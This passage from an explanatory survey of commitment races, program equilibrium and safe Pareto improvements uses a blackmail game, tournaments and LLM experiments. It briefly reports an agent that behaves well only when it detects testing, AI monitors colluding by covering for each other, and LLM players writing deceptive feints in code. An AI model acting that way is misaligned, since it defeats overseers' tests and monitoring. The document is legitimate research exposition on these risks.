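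A commitment comes "first" for another agent if that agent knows of it or can predict it when choosing, whatever the clock order. Suppose the boss commits on Monday and the mayor on Tuesday, but his video doesn't reach her until Wednesday. His commitment had no influence on hers, so the result is the same as if they had acted simultaneously. Now suppose he could predict on Sunday what she would do on Tuesday. Her commitment would then come first for him, although he acted a day earlier. In Kokotajlo's account, each agent learns about the others along its own timeline, and at any point it yields to the commitments it has learned of by then. If both can predict each other, each may find that the other came first, which is the loop in pair 5.

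An agent can also commit itself to a conflict while trying to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide early to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. Years later they meet, each finds the other's demands excessive, and they go to war. The boss and the mayor could end up in the same kind of conflict even if both used Nash's solution, because they could measure their gains from different baselines.

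Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could make bad commitments, because the race pushes them to commit before they have had time to work out which commitments are wise. They would do better as a group if everyone thought for longer, but each does better by committing a little sooner than the rest. Adopting updateless decision theory has the same problem, because it amounts to making many commitments at once, and an agent must still decide how long to think before adopting it.

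Another objection is that people seldom carry out devastating threats, so perhaps other agents won't either. Kokotajlo answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas a program can do so by changing its code, and that a powerful threatener may not fear retaliation or a bad reputation. Brutal threats are also more common among humans where there is no government. A further objection is that any agent foolish enough to join such a race would be too foolish to do harm. Kokotajlo says only that this would be nice but nobody should count on it.

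A reputation for never giving in makes threats pointless, but it deters only people who know about it before they commit, so it doesn't end the race. A boss who committed to a threat last year, expecting an ordinary mayor, will carry it out even if the mayor never gives in. In April 2025 a LessWrong post claimed in its title that commitment races are a technical problem that a superintelligence can easily solve, but its author later found a flaw in the proposed solution.

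### Is it worth looking?

If learning about a commitment makes a player yield to it, the player may do better not to find out. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models a game in which one player can give up an amount c of its payoff to learn exactly what the other will do, and then makes the best response. The other player can't tell whether this has happened.

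Their main example shows how simulation can benefit both sides. Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, the company takes $150,000, which includes all her savings. Without simulation, she walks away. If she can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox, there is an equilibrium in which the company instructs its AI to defect 7% of the time, while Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without simulating it.

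Simulation saves Alice $100,000 whenever the AI would have defected, so at a 7% chance of defection it is worth exactly what it costs. The company averages $25,000 whether it cooperates or defects, because defecting earns it $150,000 only the one time in six that Alice doesn't simulate. Alice gains $16,250 on average. If simulation became cheaper, the company would defect less often, but Alice would still simulate five times out of six, since that rate makes defecting no more profitable than cooperating. In another equilibrium, the company usually defects and Alice walks away without simulating.

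Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose both players would do strictly better than in any equilibrium of the original game if one of them could visibly commit to an action. Then, except in certain games with ties, letting the other player simulate that player creates an equilibrium that is better for both than all the original ones, provided simulating reduces the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount.

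But simulation can leave one or both players worse off when trust isn't the only problem. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator and hurt the player being simulated. In other games it can hurt both. In one example, two people could start a business together and earn 100 each, but one of them would then protect the profits with a password. If the other could learn the password by simulation and steal the money, the partnership would never begin. In another example, free simulation creates an equilibrium in which the simulator gets 1 instead of 2, because the other player now has reason to take an action that benefits them only if the simulator adapts to it.

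The blackmail game resembles this last case. If the boss always looks before acting, the mayor can safely refuse, because he will see that she is going to refuse and leave her alone. So she wants him to look, but he would rather not. Suppose looking lowers his payoff by 0.1 and helps him only when she is going to refuse, by sparing him a loss of 1. In one equilibrium, she refuses 10% of the time, while he looks 90% of the time and blackmails her without looking the other 10%. Her payoff is then -10 and his is 17.9, which is less than he would get if she always paid and he never looked.

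The original equilibria survive too, although the peaceful one now requires the mayor to refuse at least 99.5% of the time instead of 95.2%. Otherwise the boss would pay to simulate her and find the rare occasions when she would give in. The mayor gains nothing by simulating the boss, because giving in is a best response whatever she finds. If someone paid her to simulate him every time, she would always give in to blackmail, and the peaceful equilibria would disappear.

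All this assumes that the simulator has the right program. The other side might hand over fake code, or change the code afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues also warn that a capable agent may be able to tell a simulation from the real encounter, which would let it cooperate only when someone is testing it.

### Softening the clash without changing the demand

Making commitments lapse when they conflict may not solve the problem of blind commitment. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) considers two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before they can check what the other has done. They could agree to back down if they discover a conflict, but each might reason that the other, knowing this, will demand more and wait for it to concede. Each then has a reason to keep its commitment unconditional. Similarly,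 in the blackmail game, a mayor who refuses "unless he is committed to blackmailing me anyway" has submitted the selective refuser, which rewards the boss for submitting a rock.

Agreeing on a compromise in advance is difficult too, because the players may disagree about what would happen without one. A boss who expects to get 20 won't settle for 10, and a mayor who expects to get 0 won't settle for -5. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this disagreement. It is a change to how the players bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. If f turns a pair of programs into a new pair, then f is a safe Pareto improvement when

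u(f(C, M)) ≥ u(C, M) for both players and every pair (C, M),

and at least one player does strictly better for some pair. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery in which each has the same chance of getting it as it would have had of winning the war.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, construct such improvements from renegotiation programs. Each player starts with a default program, the one they would have submitted anyway, and puts it inside this template:

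```
C and M:
if the other program doesn't follow this template:
    respond as my default program would
otherwise:
    find what the two default programs do against each other
    if that is (1, 0) and both of us propose the same replacement:
        carry out my part of the replacement
    otherwise:
        output my default program's action
```

Suppose C's default is the rock that blackmails, M's default is the rock that refuses, and both programs propose that the boss expose the mayor with probability 1/5 and otherwise drop the matter. The boss still makes the same demand and the mayor still refuses it, but the average payoffs are (-20, -0.2) instead of (-100, -1). If the defaults don't clash, the template changes nothing.

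### Would each player take part?

Even if an improvement benefits both players when both adopt it, each player may not choose it alone. DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which each would. The players submit their programs independently, and each maximises expected payoff given their own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about the other's program. When two programs do equally well, a player prefers the one that can renegotiate. Each player is also certain that the other side won't punish renegotiation, meaning that if the programs fail to agree on a replacement, the other program responds to the renegotiation template exactly as it would have responded to the default inside it.

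Under these conditions, a player never does worse by putting a default into the template. If the other program accepts the same replacement, the player does at least as well as with the default alone, and otherwise the outcome is the same. Each player therefore prefers some renegotiation program to an ordinary one.

The players might still propose different replacements and then disagree about which one to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, each player is willing to renegotiate at least to the point where they get their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve on without hurting the other player. In the blackmail game, the efficient outcomes run from (0, 0) to (-10, 20), so this guarantees the mayor at least -10 and the boss at least 0. The programs could reach (-10, 0) if the boss blackmailed the mayor about 10.4% of the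 time and she refused 20 demands out of 21.

At that point a clash leaves each player exactly as badly off as surrendering would have, so offering this fallback gives a player who was going to yield no reward for clashing instead. But it doesn't punish stubbornness either, so the boss can blackmail the mayor and she can refuse him without either risking a worse result than surrender. They may then clash every time, which is much better than (-100, -1) but leaves the mayor worse off than if the boss had never approached her.

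This is a problem for the mayor, because her only protection is that the boss loses 1 when she refuses. Suppose he is 96% sure that her default program refuses. Without renegotiation, he expects 0.04 × 20 - 0.96 = -0.16 from blackmailing her, so he leaves her alone. If he also expects her program to accept the replacement at (-20, -0.2), he expects 0.04 × 20 - 0.96 × 0.2 = 0.608, so he blackmails her. If her default does refuse, she gets -20 instead of the 0 she would have had if he had left her alone. The template improved the result for every pair of defaults, but it also changed which default he submitted.

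DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that a player might impose before taking part. Participation independence requires the other side's demands to be the same as if the player hadn't taken part. Foreknowledge independence requires them to be the same as if the other side had known in advance that the player wouldn't take part. The boss meets the first condition because he submits his default without seeing M, but he fails the second because he would have left the mayor alone if he had known that M wouldn't renegotiate. Researchers haven't settled whether the second condition is necessary, but in this example only that condition would protect the mayor.

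### Why the blackmail game is hard to improve

One way to improve payoffs without changing anyone's incentives is to rescale them all together. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) does this with token games. The players write moves on paper, reveal them, and then act as they have agreed to for that combination of moves. In a version of Chicken, each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. Each driver then gets -2 instead of -9 in a crash, while a driver who wins still gets 5. Because every payoff changes by the same linear rule, the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, and should play the token game as they would have played the original.

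The blackmail game can't have a token game like this, even if the players can also commit to destroying some of their own payoffs. Nobody can improve (0, 0) or (-10, 20) for one player without hurting the other, so both outcomes must stay the same. The straight-line rule for the mayor's payoffs therefore leaves 0 and -10 unchanged, which means it leaves every number unchanged. The same is true of the rule for the boss's payoffs, which leaves 0 and 20 unchanged, so the clash has to stay at (-100, -1).

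A similar calculation shows that if the two could transfer payoffs to each other, measured in the same units, a token game could help only the boss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the token outcome. Such improvements exist in almost every game where the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total, but they need an outsider willing to bet on what the players will do.

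### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal gives the boss something else to threaten. Suppose there is a plaster bust in the town hall that the mayor doesn't care about. She submits a program that treats a threat to smash the bust exactly like a threat to publish her secrets:

```
M:  if C threatens the secrets or the bust:
        refuse with probability q
        otherwise give in
```

The boss loses 0.99 by smashing the bust, slightly less than the 1 he loses by publishing the secrets. His demand and her chance of refusing, q, are the same under either threat, so he expects 20 - 20.99q from threatening the bust and 20 - 21q from threatening the secrets. He therefore threatens the bust whenever she might refuse. If q is 1/2, he gets 9.505 on average instead of 9.5, and she gets -5 instead of -55, because she now loses only a bust if she refuses.

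This also largely avoids the problem with the less damaging clash. To deter him, she has to refuse 95.28% of the time instead of 95.24%, so he is barely more inclined to blackmail her. DiGiovanni calls a policy concession-equivalent if someone following it is equally likely to give in to the two kinds of threat when both would leave the threatener with almost the same loss. If she refused threats to the bust more often, he would go back to threatening the secrets.

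Now the mayor is the one tempted to refuse everyone, whatever they threaten, if she expects only the bust to suffer. A boss who suspects this has no reason to cooperate. The order of her decisions therefore matters. If she chooses q before she makes herself care about the bust, she can set it high without risking anything she cares about, whereas if she already cares about the bust, she has something to lose when she chooses. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

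The agenda lists further gaps in the case for taking part. The 2024 results assume that players commit independently. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but nobody has fully checked what happens when one side can announce its commitment first. The assumption about punishment may also fail if players respond to crude information. For example, a boss might demand more from anyone who uses safe Pareto improvements at all, without examining how their program would respond. One of the 2024 programs is open to this kind of exploitation because it makes its fallback offer unconditionally, and DiGiovanni thinks it needs reworking.

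The results also require each side to verify what the other's program would have done in situations that never arise. A surrogate goal might require less verification, because the boss would only have to check that the mayor now cares about the bust. But an agent that has already committed never to change its goals can't adopt a surrogate one, even if both sides would benefit.

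## What has been found by running such programs?

The equilibria described so far assume that players know exactly what they face and make no programming mistakes. Neither assumption held in the tests people have run. Nearly all of these tests use the prisoner's dilemma or something close to it, and none uses the payoffs of blackmail or Chicken. So they can show how well programs read or run each other, and which kinds do well in a mixed population, but not who gives way when the boss and the mayor both hold out.

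### Programs that could read each other's code

In 2013 Alex Mennen organised a prisoner's dilemma tournament on LessWrong. The 21 entries were written in Scheme, a language that makes it easy for one program to run another's text. Each program received its opponent's source code, had ten seconds to answer, and played every other program once. Mutual cooperation gave each side 2 points and mutual defection gave each 1. A program that defected against a cooperator got 3, and the cooperator got 0. The average program scored 29.4 points over its 20 matches, compared with the 40 each would have scored if all had cooperated and the 20 if all had defected.

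A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff for cooperating, and its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. Hanging was therefore never better than defecting. But the rule penalised the program that failed even if its opponent had caused the failure, and an entrant called Quinn exploited this. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so any opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit. Against an opponent that was going to defect anyway, Quinn got 1 point with or without the delay, but the opponent got 0 instead of 1 if it timed out. At least one program timed out this way.

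Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, writes that attempts to analyse opponents failed so thoroughly in this tournament that the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. The official scores in *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* (2013) bear out the part about the top three. But they come from a single run, and a commenter later ran the whole tournament another 100 times:

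| Entry | How it played | Official score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated only with programs that always cooperate | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Ran its opponent, then nearly always defected | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | Ran its opponent and tried to fool simple tests | 34 | 34.4 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tossed a fair coin | 36 | 32.5 |
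| rpglover64 | Tossed a fair coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| Three identical entries | Always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 each |

The three identical programs finished up to 4 points apart in the official run, while only 3 points separated first place from third. The winner was also lucky that her program defected against 19 of its 20 opponents, since it would defect that often only about 7% of the time.

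A simple calculation shows why choosing at random can win a single run without being a good strategy. Suppose a program cooperates with probability p whatever it faces. Against a rock that always cooperates, it gets 3 - p on average. Against a program that runs it once and copies the result, the simulated choice and the real one are separate draws, so its average is

2p² + 3p(1 - p) + (1 - p)² = 1 + p.

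The coin's expected total against *a* rocks and *b* copiers is *a*(3 - *p*) + *b*(1 + *p*). This is highest at *p* = 0 if there are more rocks and at *p* = 1 if there are more copiers, so a coin never beats the better of the two fixed actions against these opponents. But the coin makes the score less predictable, and one commenter pointed out that the top places in a short contest tend to go to the entries whose scores vary most.

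Quinn's and selbram's programs did look at their opponents, but mainly used what they found to defect. selbram's was a copier with an extra check, meant to make it defect against anything that didn't simulate its opponents properly. selbram had expected many other copiers and much mutual cooperation. Instead, the program defected against everyone in the official run, and seven opponents cooperated with it anyway. Another commenter found that five of the seven would also have cooperated with a program that always defects. Nobody entered such a program, but it would probably have finished near the top.

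Some of the conditioners failed for reasons already seen in the blackmail game. The rules came with a sample program that ran its opponent on the text of a rock that always cooperates, and then copied the result. Like version (b) of the boss's program, it tested only how its opponent treated a rock. BloodyShrimp wrote a program that cooperated with such rocks, hoping it would pass this kind of test and then defect. The program scored one point less against each of the three real rocks in the tournament than it would have by defecting.

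Other programs failed because of simple mistakes. One entrant, nshepperd, wrote a careful program that conditioned its move on its opponent's behaviour, but it crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other programs, which was the kind it most needed to understand. The entry that finished last searched its opponent's text for particular words, and it cooperated with selbram's program because that text contained the word "quine".

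So Glass is right about the top three, but the tournament is weak evidence that conditioners can't work. Several of the people who tried hardest admitted afterwards that they had prepared for opponents like themselves, but many of the programs they met ignored their opponents. A boss who writes an elaborate test for clever mayors could make the same mistake if most mayors ignore what the boss does.

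### Programs that could only run each other

A second LessWrong tournament, in 2014, hid the source code but let each program run its opponent with any history of earlier moves. Eleven programs met in matches of 100 rounds. In each round, mutual cooperation was worth 3 points and mutual defection 1, and a lone defector got 5 while the cooperator got 0. After all the matches, the organiser dropped the lower-scoring half and started again with the rest, until there was a winner or a tie. The organiser repeated this whole process 1,000 times. Taking more than five seconds over a move counted as defecting.

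Programs could simulate each other here without looping forever. In round 10, a program could run its opponent as it would behave in round 11, and that copy could look ahead to round 12. Round 100 was the last, so the chain had to end even without grounding. Several programs also gave each simulation a time limit, and one of them treated a slow answer as a sign that its opponent was simulating too.

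CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot tied for first in 963 of the 1,000 repetitions. All three used simulation to find out whether an opponent would punish a defection, and they generally cooperated if it would and defected if it wouldn't. The program that always defected never survived the first cut.

Repetition, rather than simulation, explains much of the rock's defeat. In a 100-round match, a program can remember a defection and punish it in a later round. One entry that ran no simulations played tit for tat and defected for good against anyone who departed from that strategy. It survived the first cut in all 1,000 repetitions and had the second-highest average score at that stage. DavidMonRoBot's author thought that ordinary tit for tat would have done about as well as his program. The boss and the mayor meet only once, so neither could use memory in this way.

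Unlike the original games, tournaments also reward harming a rival. The program TatForTit won 32 of the repetitions, partly by defecting just before the end. In one match it gave up about 2 points to take 5 from CheeseBot, which makes sense for a player who needs to avoid elimination but not for one who only wants points.

### Language models as players

Large language models, AI systems that can write and explain code, make it possible to test conditioners without relying on a few volunteers. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether such models can predict what a program will do. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked the models whether each one would cooperate in all of ten rounds against a rock that always cooperates. They checked each answer by running the program.

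The best model Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. To check that it wasn't relying on helpful names such as "tit for tat", they removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Accuracy fell only to 84.2%. Weaker models improved a great deal when they could reason step by step before answering, with one rising from 40.2% to 79.7%. Programs that make random choices were harder for all the models to predict, and such choices also caused trouble for the simulators in 2013.

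This is much better at handling a reworded program than comparing texts, but it might not be good enough for the blackmail game. Suppose the boss's program uses a model that is right 88% of the time when it reports that M will refuse. If he blackmails the mayor anyway, he expects

20 × 0.12 - 0.88 = 1.52,

which is more than the 0 he gets by leaving her alone. She would be committed to refusing, and he would have read her commitment correctly, but she would still get -100. To deter him, a report of refusal has to be right more than 95.2% of the time. Newer models may manage this, although the test, like version (b), only asks how a program treats a rock.

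Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, the model described a strategy in words and turned it into a program, which received its opponent's code and played ten rounds. Before the next stage, each side could study the code its opponent had just used and rewrite its own, so commitments lasted for only one stage. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. Each player in the Coin Game has a colour and loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of that colour.

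The programs differed depending on the instructions given to the model. Some players were told only to maximise their payoff, some were also told not to deceive or exploit anyone, and some were allowed to deceive whenever it helped. The cooperative players wrote many defences against exploitation and did most of the direct imitation of opponents. The deceptive players tried to exploit others most often, and only they wrote feints, which are meant to mislead an opponent who reads the code. But they did not do much better than the players they tried to deceive. In the terms of the blackmail game, these programs are mostly conditioners that look for patterns in the opponent's text, so misleading text is an obvious way to attack them.

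### Strategies in plain English

Glass argues that if a program asks a language model what its opponent's code means, the code is unnecessary, because the players could write their strategies in ordinary language and have the model apply them. In his game, one player, the dictator, either splits a sum of money equally with the other or takes it all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each pair of strategies is played twice, with the roles swapped the second time, and each strategy is also played against a copy of itself.

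Payoffs grow with the logarithm of the money, so extra money matters less to a player who already has some. When the sum is 60, sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by ln 61 - ln 31, or about 0.68, and raises the recipient's by ln 31, or about 3.43. A player therefore gains overall from sharing with five others if this persuades one more player to share in return.

Glass wrote nine strategies for the first tournament. They appear below in order of their final score, with counts taken from the model's decisions:

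| Strategy | Shares with | Receives a share from |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror: share with those who would share with you | 8 | 8 |
| Coalition: share with cooperators, except overly generous ones | 3 | 7 |
| Chivalry: treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 5 | 7 |
| Share with those who reciprocate cooperation | 7 | 7 |
| Share with those who seem kind | 8 | 7 |
| Share with those whose copies would cooperate with each other | 8 | 7 |
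| Share with those whose decisions depend on the recipient | 7 | 6 |
| Always share | 9 | 5 |
| Always take | 0 | 1 |

The two rocks came last. The one that always takes received a share only from the one that always shares. Glass concludes that conditional cooperation does well and that fixed strategies are weakly dominated, meaning that some other strategy does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. But this conclusion comes from comparing strategies within a fixed list. The mayor's selective refuser also weakly dominated her refusing rock in a list like this, but choosing it encouraged the boss to blackmail her. To find out whether something similar could happen here, the people writing rival strategies would have to respond to one another.

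The winning strategy, Mirror, is the plain-English version of a program that runs its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs would never halt, but the model has to return a decision, and it had both copies of Mirror share. Glass notes that both taking would have been equally consistent with their rules. Most people would probably prefer to break this tie by sharing, but if the boss and the mayor both submitted "match what the other does", the way the model broke the tie would decide who wins.

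The model always answers, but it can reply in the wrong format or misread a strategy. If the format was wrong, the software asked again, up to three attempts in all. The model never ran out of attempts in the 281 decisions that Glass released. Misreading is the more serious danger. A cooperative strategy loses 3.43 for each player who wrongly takes it for a selfish one, about five times as much as it loses by sharing with someone it shouldn't have.

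Coalition and Chivalry come closest to a clash of commitments. Coalition takes from players who share with exploiters, because they help exploiters survive. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from a player who always shares. Both rules are supposed to protect cooperation, but when the two strategies met, each took from the other, though neither had made a demand. Each got 4.11 over the two rounds, whereas both would have got 6.87 by sharing. This is a small version of Kokotajlo's war between two AIs with different standards of fairness.

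### How much each side can see

The programs in these tests either saw all of their opponent's code or could run it freely. Duclaux and colleagues vary how much each program learns. A program receives a belief instead of its opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. With full transparency, it gives the true program probability 1. With no transparency, it is the same whatever the opponent submits, and the players are back in the original game. As in their work on proofs, they consider only programs that halt, which here means halting on every possible belief.

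Duclaux and colleagues also track which programs spread, using replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which a program becomes more common when it earns more than the population's average and rarer when it earns less. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much evolution selected. They see this partly as a warning, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work may cooperate by covering for each other. It could therefore be safer to limit what such systems know about one another.

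In the blackmail game, it matters whose program is visible. Suppose that with probability t, C detects what M will do, and that otherwise it gets no information and blackmails the mayor. If the mayor submits a rock that refuses, she gets -100(1 - t) on average. If she submits one that gives in, she gets -10. Refusing is better only when t is above 90%. Making M more visible can therefore protect her, but making C more visible to M can help a boss who submits a rock that blackmails. Unlike the boss and the mayor, the players in the prisoner's dilemma share an interest in being visible, because each wants the other to see that they will cooperate if the other does.

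Evolution also works differently with these payoffs. Consider a population of bosses and a population of mayors that consist only of rocks. Let f be the share of mayors who refuse and p the share of bosses who blackmail. If both populations follow replicator dynamics, with their payoffs in the same units, the shares change at the rates

df/dt = -90p f(1 - f)
dp/dt = (20 - 21f) p(1 - p).

Refusers become rarer whenever there is any blackmail, while blackmailers become rarer only when f is above 20/21. Blackmail therefore ends only if the blackmailers disappear before f falls to that level. Dividing one equation by the other shows that f^20(1 - f)/(1 - p)^90 stays constant over time, which gives the tipping point. If 99% of mayors refuse at the start, blackmail still takes over when more than about 0.9% of bosses begin as blackmailers. This threshold depends heavily on how fast each side adapts.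 If mayors changed their programs at a tenth of the speed, it would be about 8%, because more of them would still be refusing when the blackmailers began to disappear.
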